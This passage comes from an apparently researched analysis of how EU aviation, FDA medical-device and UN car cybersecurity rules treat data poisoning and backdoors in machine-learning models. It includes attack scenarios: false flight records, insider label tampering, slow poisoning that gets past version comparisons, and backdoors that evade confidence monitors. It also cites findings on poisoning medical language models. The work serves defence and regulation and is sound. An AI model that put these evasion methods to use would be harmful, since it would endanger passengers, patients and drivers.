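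Authorities have introduced the rules gradually, assessing each ISMS in four stages: present, suitable, operational and effective. Companies had to reach only the first two by the date their regulation took effect, which meant having defined roles, a security policy and procedures for managing risks and incidents. EASA advised authorities to be lenient with manufacturers and airports until 22 February 2026, when the authorities' own duties began. It has also given the organisations it oversees 18 months to make their systems fully operational. Counting from October 2025, aircraft designers would have until April 2027, so some may still have procedures that look suitable but have had little use.

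No company appears to have published how it applies Part-IS to training data. Early legal commentary is general. Mondaq's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, for example, advises companies to assess how mature their security is and to review contracts with critical suppliers. Companies that train models should include data suppliers in that review, even those with small contracts. An inspector could ask to see the results and a list of the data sources for each safety-relevant model, but EASA's Part-IS guidance does not specifically call for such a list.

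## European guidance and proposed rules for machine learning in aviation

Under Part-IS, companies must work out for themselves that training data need protection. EASA discusses poisoning by name in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA can bring it into a certification project through a *Certification Review Item*, which records how the agency and the applicant will deal with a question the normal rules do not settle.

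Issue 2 covers two levels of AI. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems work with a person as a team and may take some decisions under human supervision.

### The three security objectives

Section C.2.3 of the concept paper sets out three objectives for anyone seeking approval of a system that contains machine learning:

- IS-01: identify the information security risks to safety for each system and its datasets, including threats specific to machine learning.
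- IS-02: document how to reduce those risks.
- IS-03: verify that the chosen security controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

EASA's information security objectives for machine learning follow the same order as the risk assessment in AMC 20-42. EASA also applies AMC 20-42, with adaptations, to machine learning on aircraft, and suggests borrowing its principles for air traffic control and other fields that have no equivalent yet. The objectives' main addition to AMC 20-42 is that IS-01 covers datasets.

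EASA names poisoning in the *anticipated means of compliance*, a method it expects to accept for meeting the objective, rather than in the objective itself. Under EASA's wording, an applicant "should" meet the objective but only "could" consider evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks in doing so. This doesn't strictly rule out ignoring poisoning, but an applicant who did so would find it hard to argue that it had identified the threats specific to machine learning. For more detail, EASA refers applicants to the lists of threats and controls in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

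One of EASA's example applications is a model that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend, for air traffic control. Suppose a provider trains such a model on archived ADS-B data to which an attacker has added false flights that show one type of aircraft climbing faster than it can. A controller who trusted the model's prediction might leave that aircraft too little room to climb over another.

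Under IS-01, the provider would list false flights as a threat, along with the ways they could get into the archive. Under IS-02, it might decide to compare signal arrival times at several receivers and to check a sample of flights against its own radar. Under IS-03, it could plant known false flights in a copy of the data and count how many its checks miss. To be 95% confident that the checks miss no more than 1%, it would need to plant about 300 flights and detect them all, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The result would apply only to false flights like the planted ones.

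EASA's own example of a technique for IS-03 is STRIP, which would be little use for a model that predicts a number.

### What ORG-02 adds for organisations

The concept paper also has provisions for organisations that build or use a model. Under ORG-02, they should continuously assess information security risks during the design, production and operation of a machine-learning application. EASA wrote this provision to prepare them for Part-IS, and in the same chapter it gives "data poisoning in development" as an example of what they will have to manage to comply. This is good evidence of how EASA reads Part-IS, although the guidance dates from before the rules applied.

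EASA suggests that organisations consider unauthorised changes to training, validation and test data. *Validation data* are examples that a developer uses during training to compare versions of a model. EASA also mentions *sponge examples*, inputs designed to make a model compute so slowly that it becomes unusable.

Including test data is sensible, because an attacker who can change them can hide the effects of poisoned training data. Suppose a contractor labels the training and test images for a crack detector, and marks one kind of crack as harmless in both sets. If 10 of the 200 cracks in the test set are of this kind, a model that misses all 10 will appear to have classified them correctly. With correct labels, the test would show that the model missed 5% of the cracks.

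ORG-02 is narrower than IS-01 in that it refers to "unauthorised alterations". The guidance on IS-01 describes an attacker who alters data to change the algorithm's behaviour "in a chosen direction", and does not mention permission. The buyer of a lapsed web domain therefore fits IS-01 better. An organisation that wants its risk assessment to serve both purposes should use the broader IS-01 description.

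Two further provisions could help uncover poisoning. Under ORG-05, the organisation should have a way for suppliers, users and others to report possible vulnerabilities. ORG-06 calls for safety-related AI systems that outsiders, including the approving authority, can audit.

### Data-management objectives

EASA designed its data-management objectives mainly to make datasets correct, complete and representative. The applicant writes down quality requirements for the data and then checks the data against them. The objectives can also expose some kinds of poisoning, and EASA notes that several of ENISA's security controls overlap with its learning-assurance objectives. The table shows four of the data-management objectives and how well each would probably work against poisoning.

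| Objective | What the applicant should do | Poison it could expose | Poison it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM-01 | Choose sources and collect data that suit the intended operating conditions | Data from an unsuitable source | Poison from an approved source |
| DM-02-SL | Check that labels meet the quality requirements | Wrong labels | Clean-label poison |
| DM-06 | Keep training, validation and test data separate | General degradation, if the test data are clean | Backdoors |
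| DM-07 | Check the data throughout their preparation | Changes made between two steps | Poison present from the start |

Whether the later checks also serve as security checks depends on the quality requirements the applicant writes. A requirement that every image show a runway in daylight does not establish who supplied the image, so the applicant would also need to require a signed record of each image's source.

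Objective CM-01 covers version control, reproducibility, archiving and how long to keep records. Meeting it would not detect poisoned data, but archived datasets would help investigators trace it later. EASA also expects to need new guidance on which AI-related design information manufacturers must keep under existing airworthiness rules. This information could include training data.

For supervised learning, applicants should also provide evidence that they can reproduce the training process. Repeating the training could reveal that someone interfered with the original run, but it would not reveal poisoned data, because the second model would learn from the same examples.

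EASA has separate objectives for models that an applicant reuses or buys ready-made. The applicant should assess the effects of reuse, analyse any functions it does not need and prepare to deactivate them. A backdoor is one such function, but the applicant must know about it to deactivate it.

### How the objectives scale with risk

EASA varies its objectives by AI level and by *assurance level*, the grade that engineers give a component based on how dangerous its failure would be. Depending on the assurance level, the applicant should satisfy an objective "with independence", should satisfy it without that requirement, or may decide whether to satisfy it. "With independence" generally means that someone other than the developer checks the work.

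EASA scales the three IS objectives a second time where security measures have a security assurance level, as they do in aircraft certification. At some levels, the applicant has to negotiate with the authority over whether and how to meet an objective. In the main list of objectives, EASA mentions this second scale beside IS-02 and IS-03 but not IS-01, so it probably expects applicants to identify the risks even when it would accept less work on reducing them.

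Grading is harder for datasets than for components, because one dataset can be used to train several models. A company might use the same image archive to train a model that sorts photographs and another that looks for cracks. The archive's protection should match the use where errors are more dangerous.

EASA also limits where applicants can use machine learning. For now, it does not accept machine-learning constituents that contain aircraft components at assurance levels A or B, the two strictest, and it sets similar limits for ground systems. Engineers can sometimes lower a component's level when the design contains independent protection, but EASA does not allow this inside a machine-learning constituent.

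EASA introduced these limits because it has little experience with the technology and because some of the hardest objectives have no methods of compliance. The limits also restrict what an attacker could achieve with a poisoned model. However, safety engineers assign these levels partly by assuming that unrelated failures rarely coincide, and an attacker with a backdoor might be able to wait for bad weather or another fault before using the trigger.

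### EASA's case for failing safely

EASA wants systems containing machine learning to withstand unforeseen attacks or fail safely, because there are "no commonly recognised protection measures" that work in all cases. It adds that a model's protection may weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology.

Within about two years of the STRIP defence's publication, other researchers described attacks that evaded it. Aircraft often stay in service for decades, so a manufacturer cannot assume that the defences it tested at certification will remain effective.

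EASA's concept paper also describes ways to limit the harm from a faulty model. A monitor can check the model's output and switch to a conventional backup, or the user can turn the function off. EASA accepts these measures as compensation when an applicant cannot fully explain a model or fully meet the learning assurance objectives, but not when security work is missing. An applicant with a good backup would therefore still have to assess the risk of poisoning.

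EASA wants systems to monitor whether inputs and outputs stay within specified limits and whether the model is confident enough in its answer, but a backdoored model could pass all of these checks. The *BadNets* model, for example, misclassified a real stop sign with 95% confidence. Checking the model's output against separate information is more useful. In the air traffic example, software could compare the predicted climb with the altitude the aircraft reaches and warn the controller when they diverge.

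EASA advises applicants who rely on duplicate components to confirm that the components' errors are uncorrelated. That check would not reveal a shared backdoor, so duplicate models also need training data from different sources.

### Special Condition SC-AI-01

The concept paper's objectives can become binding for a particular aircraft design. EASA first provided for this on 19 April 2022 with Special Condition SC-AI-01, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after receiving a proposal to put a neural network in an aircraft system. Under the special condition, the applicant must show compliance with every applicable objective in Chapter C of Issue 1 of the concept paper and plan the system's development accordingly.

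This turns a "should" in the guidance into a requirement for that project. EASA had published Issue 1 four months earlier. It held no separate public consultation on the special condition because the public had already had ten weeks to comment on the concept paper.

The special condition refers to the certification specifications for small aeroplanes. EASA justified the condition by citing gaps in those specifications on explainability and ethics, and did not mention deliberate attacks. Its list of advisory material includes standards for aircraft software and electronic hardware, but not AMC 20-42 or its associated security standards. Any duty to consider poisoning under SC-AI-01 must therefore come from the objectives in Chapter C. The applicant may also have to carry out an AMC 20-42 assessment under the ordinary cybersecurity provisions.

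SC-AI-01 comes with no accepted method of compliance, so each applicant has to agree with EASA on what evidence is enough. It also refers specifically to Issue 1, so EASA would have to change the special condition, or use another document in the project, to make the text of Issue 2 binding. In Issue 2, EASA still expects to handle the first machine-learning applications through special conditions and Certification Review Items.

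This arrangement lets EASA adapt its demands as research advances. But manufacturers cannot predict exactly what security evidence a project will need, and EASA could agree to different evidence from two applicants with similar models.

### The AI Act's indirect route into aviation

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law and mentions data poisoning. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on their training data. It also covers "model poisoning", which is tampering with pretrained components used in training. A company that downloads a backdoored network and fine-tunes it would face this threat.

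These duties do not apply directly to aircraft. Article 2 exempts AI systems in products regulated under certain laws, including aviation's Basic Regulation, from most of the Act. Article 108 instead adds paragraphs to the Basic Regulation. Under these paragraphs, when the European Commission adopts detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*. Those requirements include Article 15.

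The duty in Article 108 thus falls on the Commission. Aircraft manufacturers will have to address poisoning because of the AI Act only after the Commission adds a corresponding requirement to aviation law, and Article 108 sets no deadline for this. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account but need not copy them. It could use different wording, or decide that aviation rules such as Part-IS already provide some of the protection.

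### Changes to the AI Act in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both the AI Act and the Basic Regulation in July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The amendments postpone the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Rules for high-risk systems in certain sensitive uses now apply from 2 December 2027. According to the text that Parliament approved in June (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), the changes are needed partly because of delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

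Article 108, which links the Act to aviation, has applied since the Omnibus took effect, as have the rest of Articles 102 to 110. The Commission must therefore already take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, even though they do not yet bind companies in other industries. When an aircraft manufacturer must comply depends on when the Commission adopts those aviation rules, not on the 2028 date.

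The Omnibus also extends the link to more of the Basic Regulation, including its provisions on air operations and aerodromes. Other industries are also moving towards aviation's model. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery has moved to the same part of the Act's product list as aviation, to avoid overlapping rules.

A change to the meaning of "safety component" could matter more for poisoning. Under an introductory passage in the Council's document, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience do not have one. A model used to find cracks in aircraft parts clearly has a safety function. EASA's examples also include a tool that suggests radio frequencies to pilots, which its provider could plausibly describe as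 user assistance.

How the provider describes its product could therefore affect whether the AI Act influences the rules for it. EASA's existing safety assessment is a better guide to the danger from poisoning because it starts with what would happen if the system failed.

### The November 2025 proposal

EASA has begun writing rules that would connect the AI Act to aviation. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a non-binding proposal. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the Act's high-risk requirements. According to its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it also contains acceptable means of compliance and guidance.

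EASA's 2024 plan was to begin with a "Part-AI", a set of rules for all areas of aviation. Detailed specifications rank below binding rules because EASA issues them itself and they need a binding rule or a project's certification basis to refer to them. A second proposal is meant to provide that reference. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned this proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to the rules for each area.

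EASA's public summary does not mention information security. The proposal responds to requirements that include Article 15, so it ought to address poisoning in some way. However, it is unclear from the summary whether EASA proposes new security measures or relies on AMC 20-42 and Part-IS.

In *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, EASA gives more detail on its plans for data, which include traceability, independence between datasets, quality controls, labelling where necessary and continuing verification. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can track their inputs and processing. Taken literally, this standard would exclude many downloaded networks, because their publishers do not document their training data.

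EASA's formal plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists Regulation 2023/203, the Part-IS regulation for airlines and maintenance companies, among the laws to amend. It does not list Regulation 2022/1645, the Part-IS regulation for manufacturers. If EASA added training data to only the first, a maintenance company could have a clearer duty to protect its datasets than the aircraft's manufacturer. EASA may still deal with manufacturers through the airworthiness rules, which are on the list.

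### The reported bar on learning in service

EASA also told Halldale that the proposal does not allow models in certified environments to keep learning during operation. Developers would train them offline and introduce new versions through a controlled, documented process.

This would block the method that attackers used against Tay and Gmail's spam filter, but it would not stop poisoned operational data from reaching a later version of a model. Suppose the provider in the air traffic example retrains its model every three months on recent flights. False flight records that enter the archive in January could influence the model it releases in April.

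Offline training gives the provider time to examine the data, test the new version and keep the old one if something looks wrong. A patient attacker might still get past these checks by adding only a little poison each time. If each quarterly update raised the model's predicted climb rates by 1%, they would be about 8% too high after eight updates. A provider that compared each version only with the previous one would never see a difference of more than 1%, so it should also test every version on a fixed set of flights that it has verified independently.

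The proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system can be, as the concept paper does. EASA told Halldale that organisations would also have to monitor performance in service. Monitoring could reveal a gradual drift in climb predictions, since each prediction can soon be compared with the aircraft's actual climb.

### Issue 3 and the second proposal

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment. Like the earlier issues, it is guidance. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The consultation closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still listed only the proposed version.

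The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent during operation. A person can notice an absurd answer from a poisoned system without knowing how the attack worked, and few other safeguards work without that knowledge. When no person is watching, the system has to rely more on automatic monitors and backups.

It also adds symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or stored knowledge, and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A reinforcement-learning model may learn mostly in a simulator, where an attacker could tamper with the simulated world or the rewards in ways that checks on images and labels would not catch.

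In EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the agency suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. These include how the applicant selected, labelled and protected its datasets, and how it will detect cyber threats after deployment. The questions are advice, but an inspector could use them without waiting for new European rules.

EASA also addresses AI tools that organisations use in safety-related work. A tool may not need formal approval, known as qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the organisation should qualify it to a level that matches the risk. By this reasoning, a company that uses one model to label the training images for another should either check every label, rather than a small sample, or treat the labelling model as safety-relevant.

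The same paper lists EASA's recent work on AI but does not include the second proposal. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported from EASA's AI event in Cologne the same month and described the agency as moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. According to Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA's slides place this rulemaking in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027. Until the rulemaking is finished, applicants will have to rely on special conditions and the concept paper.

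### ED-324/ARP6983 and prEN 18282

Much of the engineering detail will probably come from industry standards. EASA plans to refer to suitable ones in its means of compliance and fill any gaps itself. The main candidate is ED-324/ARP6983, the joint EUROCAE and SAE standard for machine learning.

It is unclear whether the standard's first edition will cover deliberate attacks. After criticism from the Aerospace Industries Association, the committees writing it set up a cybersecurity subgroup, but the subgroup's results could appear in a later edition or a separate document. EASA also follows WG-72 and SC-216, the committees that write aviation's general security standards, so it could ask them to address poisoning. That could separate the experts on building datasets from the experts on how attackers might corrupt them.

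The draft European standard prEN 18282 covers AI cybersecurity across industries. Its scope, as given in iTeh's *prEN 18282*, repeats the AI Act's list of threats, including data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. The standard is also meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. The concept paper has no such criteria for IS-03, where the applicant and EASA have to agree on what counts as effective.

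Even a finished prEN 18282 would not automatically cover aircraft, because the AI Act applies to aviation only through aviation rules. EASA follows the work of JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI, and could refer to the standard or borrow its criteria. It would first have to check that the criteria are strict enough, since protection that suits a recruitment program may not be enough for a system that helps keep aircraft apart.

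## How medical device and car rules treat poisoning

Some medical devices and cars also contain machine learning, and their makers must meet separate cybersecurity rules. Researchers have published poisoning experiments on medical data, but not on aviation data.

### Medical misinformation in training text

Alber and colleagues at New York University published the best-known of these experiments in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They used The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of The Pile's documents mentioned these topics.

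The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, then trained models on versions of The Pile in which these articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. The models gave more harmful answers on the targeted topics and also on medical topics that the researchers had not targeted.

The researchers also tested much smaller amounts. With misinformation in only 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers were wrong, according to TechSpot. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes a related result from the paper, in which replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The increase is more useful than the 7% figure because an unpoisoned model also makes mistakes. It is fairly modest, but the attack needed only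 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the poison must make up a constant share of the text, since 0.001% of 2 trillion tokens is 20 million, or 40,000 articles of 500 tokens each. A constant share is more plausible here than a small fixed number, such as the 250 documents in the backdoor study, because false claims about vaccines have no trigger and must compete with everything accurate that the model reads about vaccines.

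The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. Changing the prompts and training the models further on instructions did not fix the poisoned models.

The researchers' proposed defence checks the model's answers instead of its training data. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the statements about them with a *knowledge graph*, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the researchers' own medical centre, reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful content. That figure does not measure false alarms, which would also matter to a busy doctor.

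This check works without knowing how someone corrupted the model, like the program that sets a minimum severity for notices to pilots. But it can only test statements that the graph covers. If a poisoned model leaves out a warning about a drug, the answer may contain nothing false.

### Poisoned fine-tuning on patient notes

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested poisoning at a later stage, during fine-tuning. They trained models on real patient notes paired with harmful advice that discouraged vaccination or recommended dangerous drug combinations or unnecessary scans.

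OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients when fine-tuned on clean examples, but for only 20.4% when fine-tuned on poisoned ones. The share of answers containing dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. Newer and larger models were not reliably harder to poison.

The poisoned models' benchmark scores were broadly similar to those of the clean ones, as Yang and colleagues report, but the vaccine model's score on one test fell from 73.6% to 69.9%, more than chance would easily explain. A developer with a clean model for comparison might have noticed the drop.

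Yang and colleagues' attack needed a lot of poisoned data because it tried to change the advice for every patient, and each clean training example taught the model the opposite of what the attacker wanted. For some types of scan, harmful recommendations stopped increasing only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, whatever the size of the dataset. That conclusion fits many backdoors but is too general to cover attacks like this one.

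Abtahi and colleagues are more convincing about how poison could enter hospital data. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff and records clerks all add data as part of their jobs, so they could poison it without breaking into any system. Privacy law also makes it harder to compare records across patients and hospitals, although the researchers consider this an operational difficulty rather than a complete barrier. In *federated learning*, each hospital trains on its own records and shares only changes to the model's parameters, so the developer never sees the data. The researchers estimate that poisoning would often go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, but their attack scenarios are hypothetical, so this figure is their own judgement.

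### Section 524B and connected medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale. Its main cybersecurity power over new devices comes from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code. The section applies to *cyber devices*, which it defines as devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

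The manufacturer of a cyber device must:

- submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- issue regular patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and urgent ones for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks
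- give the FDA a *software bill of materials*, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the device.

These duties took effect on 29 March 2023. *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) says the FDA planned to add them that October to the checklist it uses to turn away incomplete applications. Blue Goat Cyber, a consultancy, says reviewers now work from FDA guidance issued in February 2026.

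Section 524B does not mention training data. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in lung scans and built it on a network downloaded from the internet. Its bill of materials would list the program that runs the network, and might list the network itself, but would not have to list the data used to train the downloaded network or the finished product. If researchers later found a backdoor in the downloaded network, a bill of materials that included the network would at least let the company and its customers see that they were affected.

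The patching duty has a similar limit, because it covers *known* vulnerabilities and a hidden backdoor is not known. The duty to maintain secure processes is broader. The FDA could reasonably read it to include the computers where the company stores and labels its scans, but the section does not explicitly require this.

The definition of a cyber device also fits poisoning badly. Section 524B excludes a scanner that can never connect to the internet, even though it could contain the same poisoned model as a connected one. A general chatbot is normally outside the device rules if its developer does not market it for medical use, so the law might not cover a model like those in the vaccine experiment.

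### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats to AI-enabled devices. It recommends what manufacturers should include in their applications to the agency and how they should manage a device from design to retirement.

The FDA has marked the draft "Not for implementation", and the final version will contain only non-binding recommendations. Manufacturers usually follow such guidance anyway, because it describes what reviewers are likely to ask for.

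The FDA has been slow to finish the guidance. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the guidance on the second-tier list, and it was still a draft on 2 October 2026. That day, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was now a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which includes chatbots. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices and monitor them after sale.

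In November 2025, the cybersecurity group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations, identified model poisoning as a threat that calls for dedicated incident-response plans and secure design, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026).

Abtahi and colleagues criticise the FDA's approach because it focuses mainly on detecting *performance drift*, a gradual decline in accuracy as patients or equipment change. Such monitoring would probably miss a backdoor. They want manufacturers to test resistance to poisoning before a device goes on sale. They also say that the EU's AI Act does not specifically require adversarial testing of medical devices. Article 15 of the Act names data poisoning but does not prescribe a test.

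### Pre-approved updates

The FDA traditionally assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, later changes generally require another submission. This approach suits devices that rarely change, such as hip implants, better than models that developers want to retrain every few months.

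In 2019 the FDA therefore proposed the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test them, and their risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI devices dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

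Such a plan gives an attacker more opportunities. Suppose the lung-scan company adds 5,000 new scans from its customers every three months and retrains the model on everything it has collected. A technician who alters three scans a week would alter 39 in each batch, or less than 1% of it. After a year the training data would contain 156 altered scans, which is within the range that Abtahi and colleagues consider sufficient for an attack. The FDA might not review the model during that year.

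If the plan's tests only require each new version to be at least as accurate as the last, a backdoored version will probably pass. The company would do better to add security checks to the plan, such as a limit on how many scans one person or hospital can contribute over the model's lifetime.

On the other hand, if a plan already covers retraining on a corrected dataset, the company can replace a poisoned model faster because it doesn't have to wait for another review. Overall, a plan probably increases the risk from poisoning if it sets only accuracy targets, but may reduce it if it also controls where new data come from.

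### UN Regulation 155 for cars

Carmakers have had binding cybersecurity rules for several years, chiefly UN Regulation 155 (*UN Regulation No. 155*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). According to *UN R155 compliance*, a page from the vehicle-security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026. The United States does not apply it and relies on voluntary guidance.

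A manufacturer must pass two separate assessments under the regulation, as itemis' *UNECE R155* stresses. First, an authority audits the manufacturer's *cyber security management system*, its process for identifying and treating risks from development through production to use on the road. If the system passes, the manufacturer receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type, and the authority checks how the manufacturer assessed and reduced the risks for that type. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), for example, uses separate application forms and reports for the audit and the vehicle assessment.

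An annex lists threats and matching countermeasures. The threats include attacks on a manufacturer's servers, false messages sent to a car, tampering with software updates, and parts or software designed to make an attack possible. The manufacturer must consider every threat on the list and any other relevant risk.

The list does not mention machine learning or training data. Suppose a carmaker hires a company to label road-sign images, and one of its employees labels stop signs that have a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs, as in the *BadNets* experiment. The entry on compromised parts and software is the closest match, because a model trained on these labels contains a function that lets someone attack the car. If the carmaker thinks that entry fits poorly, it should still assess poisoning as another relevant risk.

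The regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from threats to electrical or electronic components. Like aviation's definition of an electronic attack, this definition is ambiguous about poisoning. The more sensible reading is that it covers poisoning, because sign recognition is a vehicle function and the poisoned model runs on one of the car's computers. A strict reader could still argue that a mislabelled image is not a threat to a component.

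### ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800

Regulation 155 sets goals but leaves most of the engineering to the manufacturer. VicOne says the industry widely uses ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, to meet the regulation. The standard is voluntary and covers the cybersecurity of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems from design to disposal.

Its central method is a threat analysis that rates both the harm an attack could do and its difficulty, as aviation's security risk assessment does. For the road-sign model, the harm could be severe, because a car might drive through a junction without stopping. The difficulty is less clear because it depends on the attacker. An employee of the labelling company could easily change labels, while an outsider might need a clean-label attack and some knowledge of the model.

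ISO/SAE 21434 does not specifically address training data. Its method covers such data only if the engineers treat the dataset as something that needs protection. The standard also expects a carmaker and its suppliers to agree in writing on who is responsible for which security tasks. A carmaker could use such an agreement to require signed records of who labelled each image.

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on AI safety in road vehicles published in December 2024, covers training data directly but is not mainly about deliberate attacks. Its guidance on datasets runs from setting requirements and collecting examples to checking and maintaining the data. Its stated scope is inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults.

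A carmaker could therefore have a security team that doesn't look for attacks on the dataset and a second team that checks the dataset only for honest mistakes. The second team might confirm that the images include enough stop signs in rain and at night without asking who could have changed the labels. EASA's non-binding concept paper deals with this better because its first security objective tells applicants to identify threats to their datasets. A carmaker could get much the same result by adding the dataset to its ISO/SAE 21434 threat analysis and using the checks in ISO/PAS 8800 as some of the countermeasures.

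The AI Act will not immediately close this gap, because its high-risk requirements reach cars only indirectly, as they do aircraft.

### Comparison with aviation

The table compares the main rules in the three sectors. It covers the European rules for aviation, including Part-IS, and the American rules for medical devices.

| | Aviation | Medical devices | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where poisoning appears by name | EASA's non-binding guidance | The FDA's draft guidance | Not in Regulation 155 |
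| Product or organisation | Both, under separate rules | Mainly each device, with some duties on the maker's processes | Both, under one regulation |
| Suppliers | The company must manage risks from outside suppliers | The maker lists software components and controls purchases under general quality rules | The manufacturer must manage supplier risks |
| Model updates | Controlled release of new versions; a proposal would bar learning in service | New application or pre-approved plan | Audited update process; the authority reviews changes that affect cybersecurity |
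| Reporting | Significant incidents and vulnerabilities within 72 hours | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days | Results of security monitoring at least once a year |

Suppose one company labels images for an aircraft maintenance firm, the lung-scan company and a carmaker, and discovers that an employee has been changing labels for all three. None of the main rules in the table applies directly to the labelling company, so whether it must tell its customers depends on its contracts with them.

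If the problem could lead to an accident or serious incident, the maintenance firm must report it within 72 hours of learning about it, even if the model has not yet missed a crack.

The lung-scan company's duty to report is less clear. It must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but it might argue that altered labels are not a malfunction until it finds a scan the model got wrong. If it replaces the model to reduce a health risk, separate FDA rules normally require it to report the correction within ten working days.

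The carmaker could include the discovery in its next annual report, although Regulation 155 calls for more frequent reports where relevant. EU vehicle law also requires it to inform the authorities immediately if its cars present a serious risk. As with the lung-scan company, someone first has to decide that the changed labels are dangerous, which is difficult before anyone has retrained the model and compared the results. Aviation's reporting rule suits poisoning best because it does not require anyone to find an injury or a faulty result first.

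The customers would also recover at different speeds. The maintenance firm could return to human inspection at once. A hospital with enough radiologists could have them read every scan without the software. The carmaker could send a corrected model over the air, but until that model was ready, the only quick protection might be to switch off sign recognition in every affected car.

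## A runway detector taken through the aviation rules

A pilot can switch off a poisoned landing aid as easily as a carmaker can switch off sign recognition, but someone has to discover the poisoning first. A hypothetical case shows which aviation controls might reveal it. The company, its supplier and the attack are invented, but the system closely follows an example EASA has published.

### EASA's visual landing example

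EASA's non-binding concept paper describes a landing system made by the Swiss company Daedalean for light aircraft approaching paved runways in daylight and good visibility. The system's only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. The pilot selects a runway, and the system shows how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. EASA puts the system at the lowest AI level because it gives the pilot information without suggesting what to do.

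A neural network finds the runway in the camera image, and conventional software crops the picture around it. A network then locates the runway's four corners. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from these corners and smooths the result over successive images.

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports flight tests of this system in Florida, where it performed well over two flights and eighteen approaches. The paper also analyses the hazards of a fully autonomous version.

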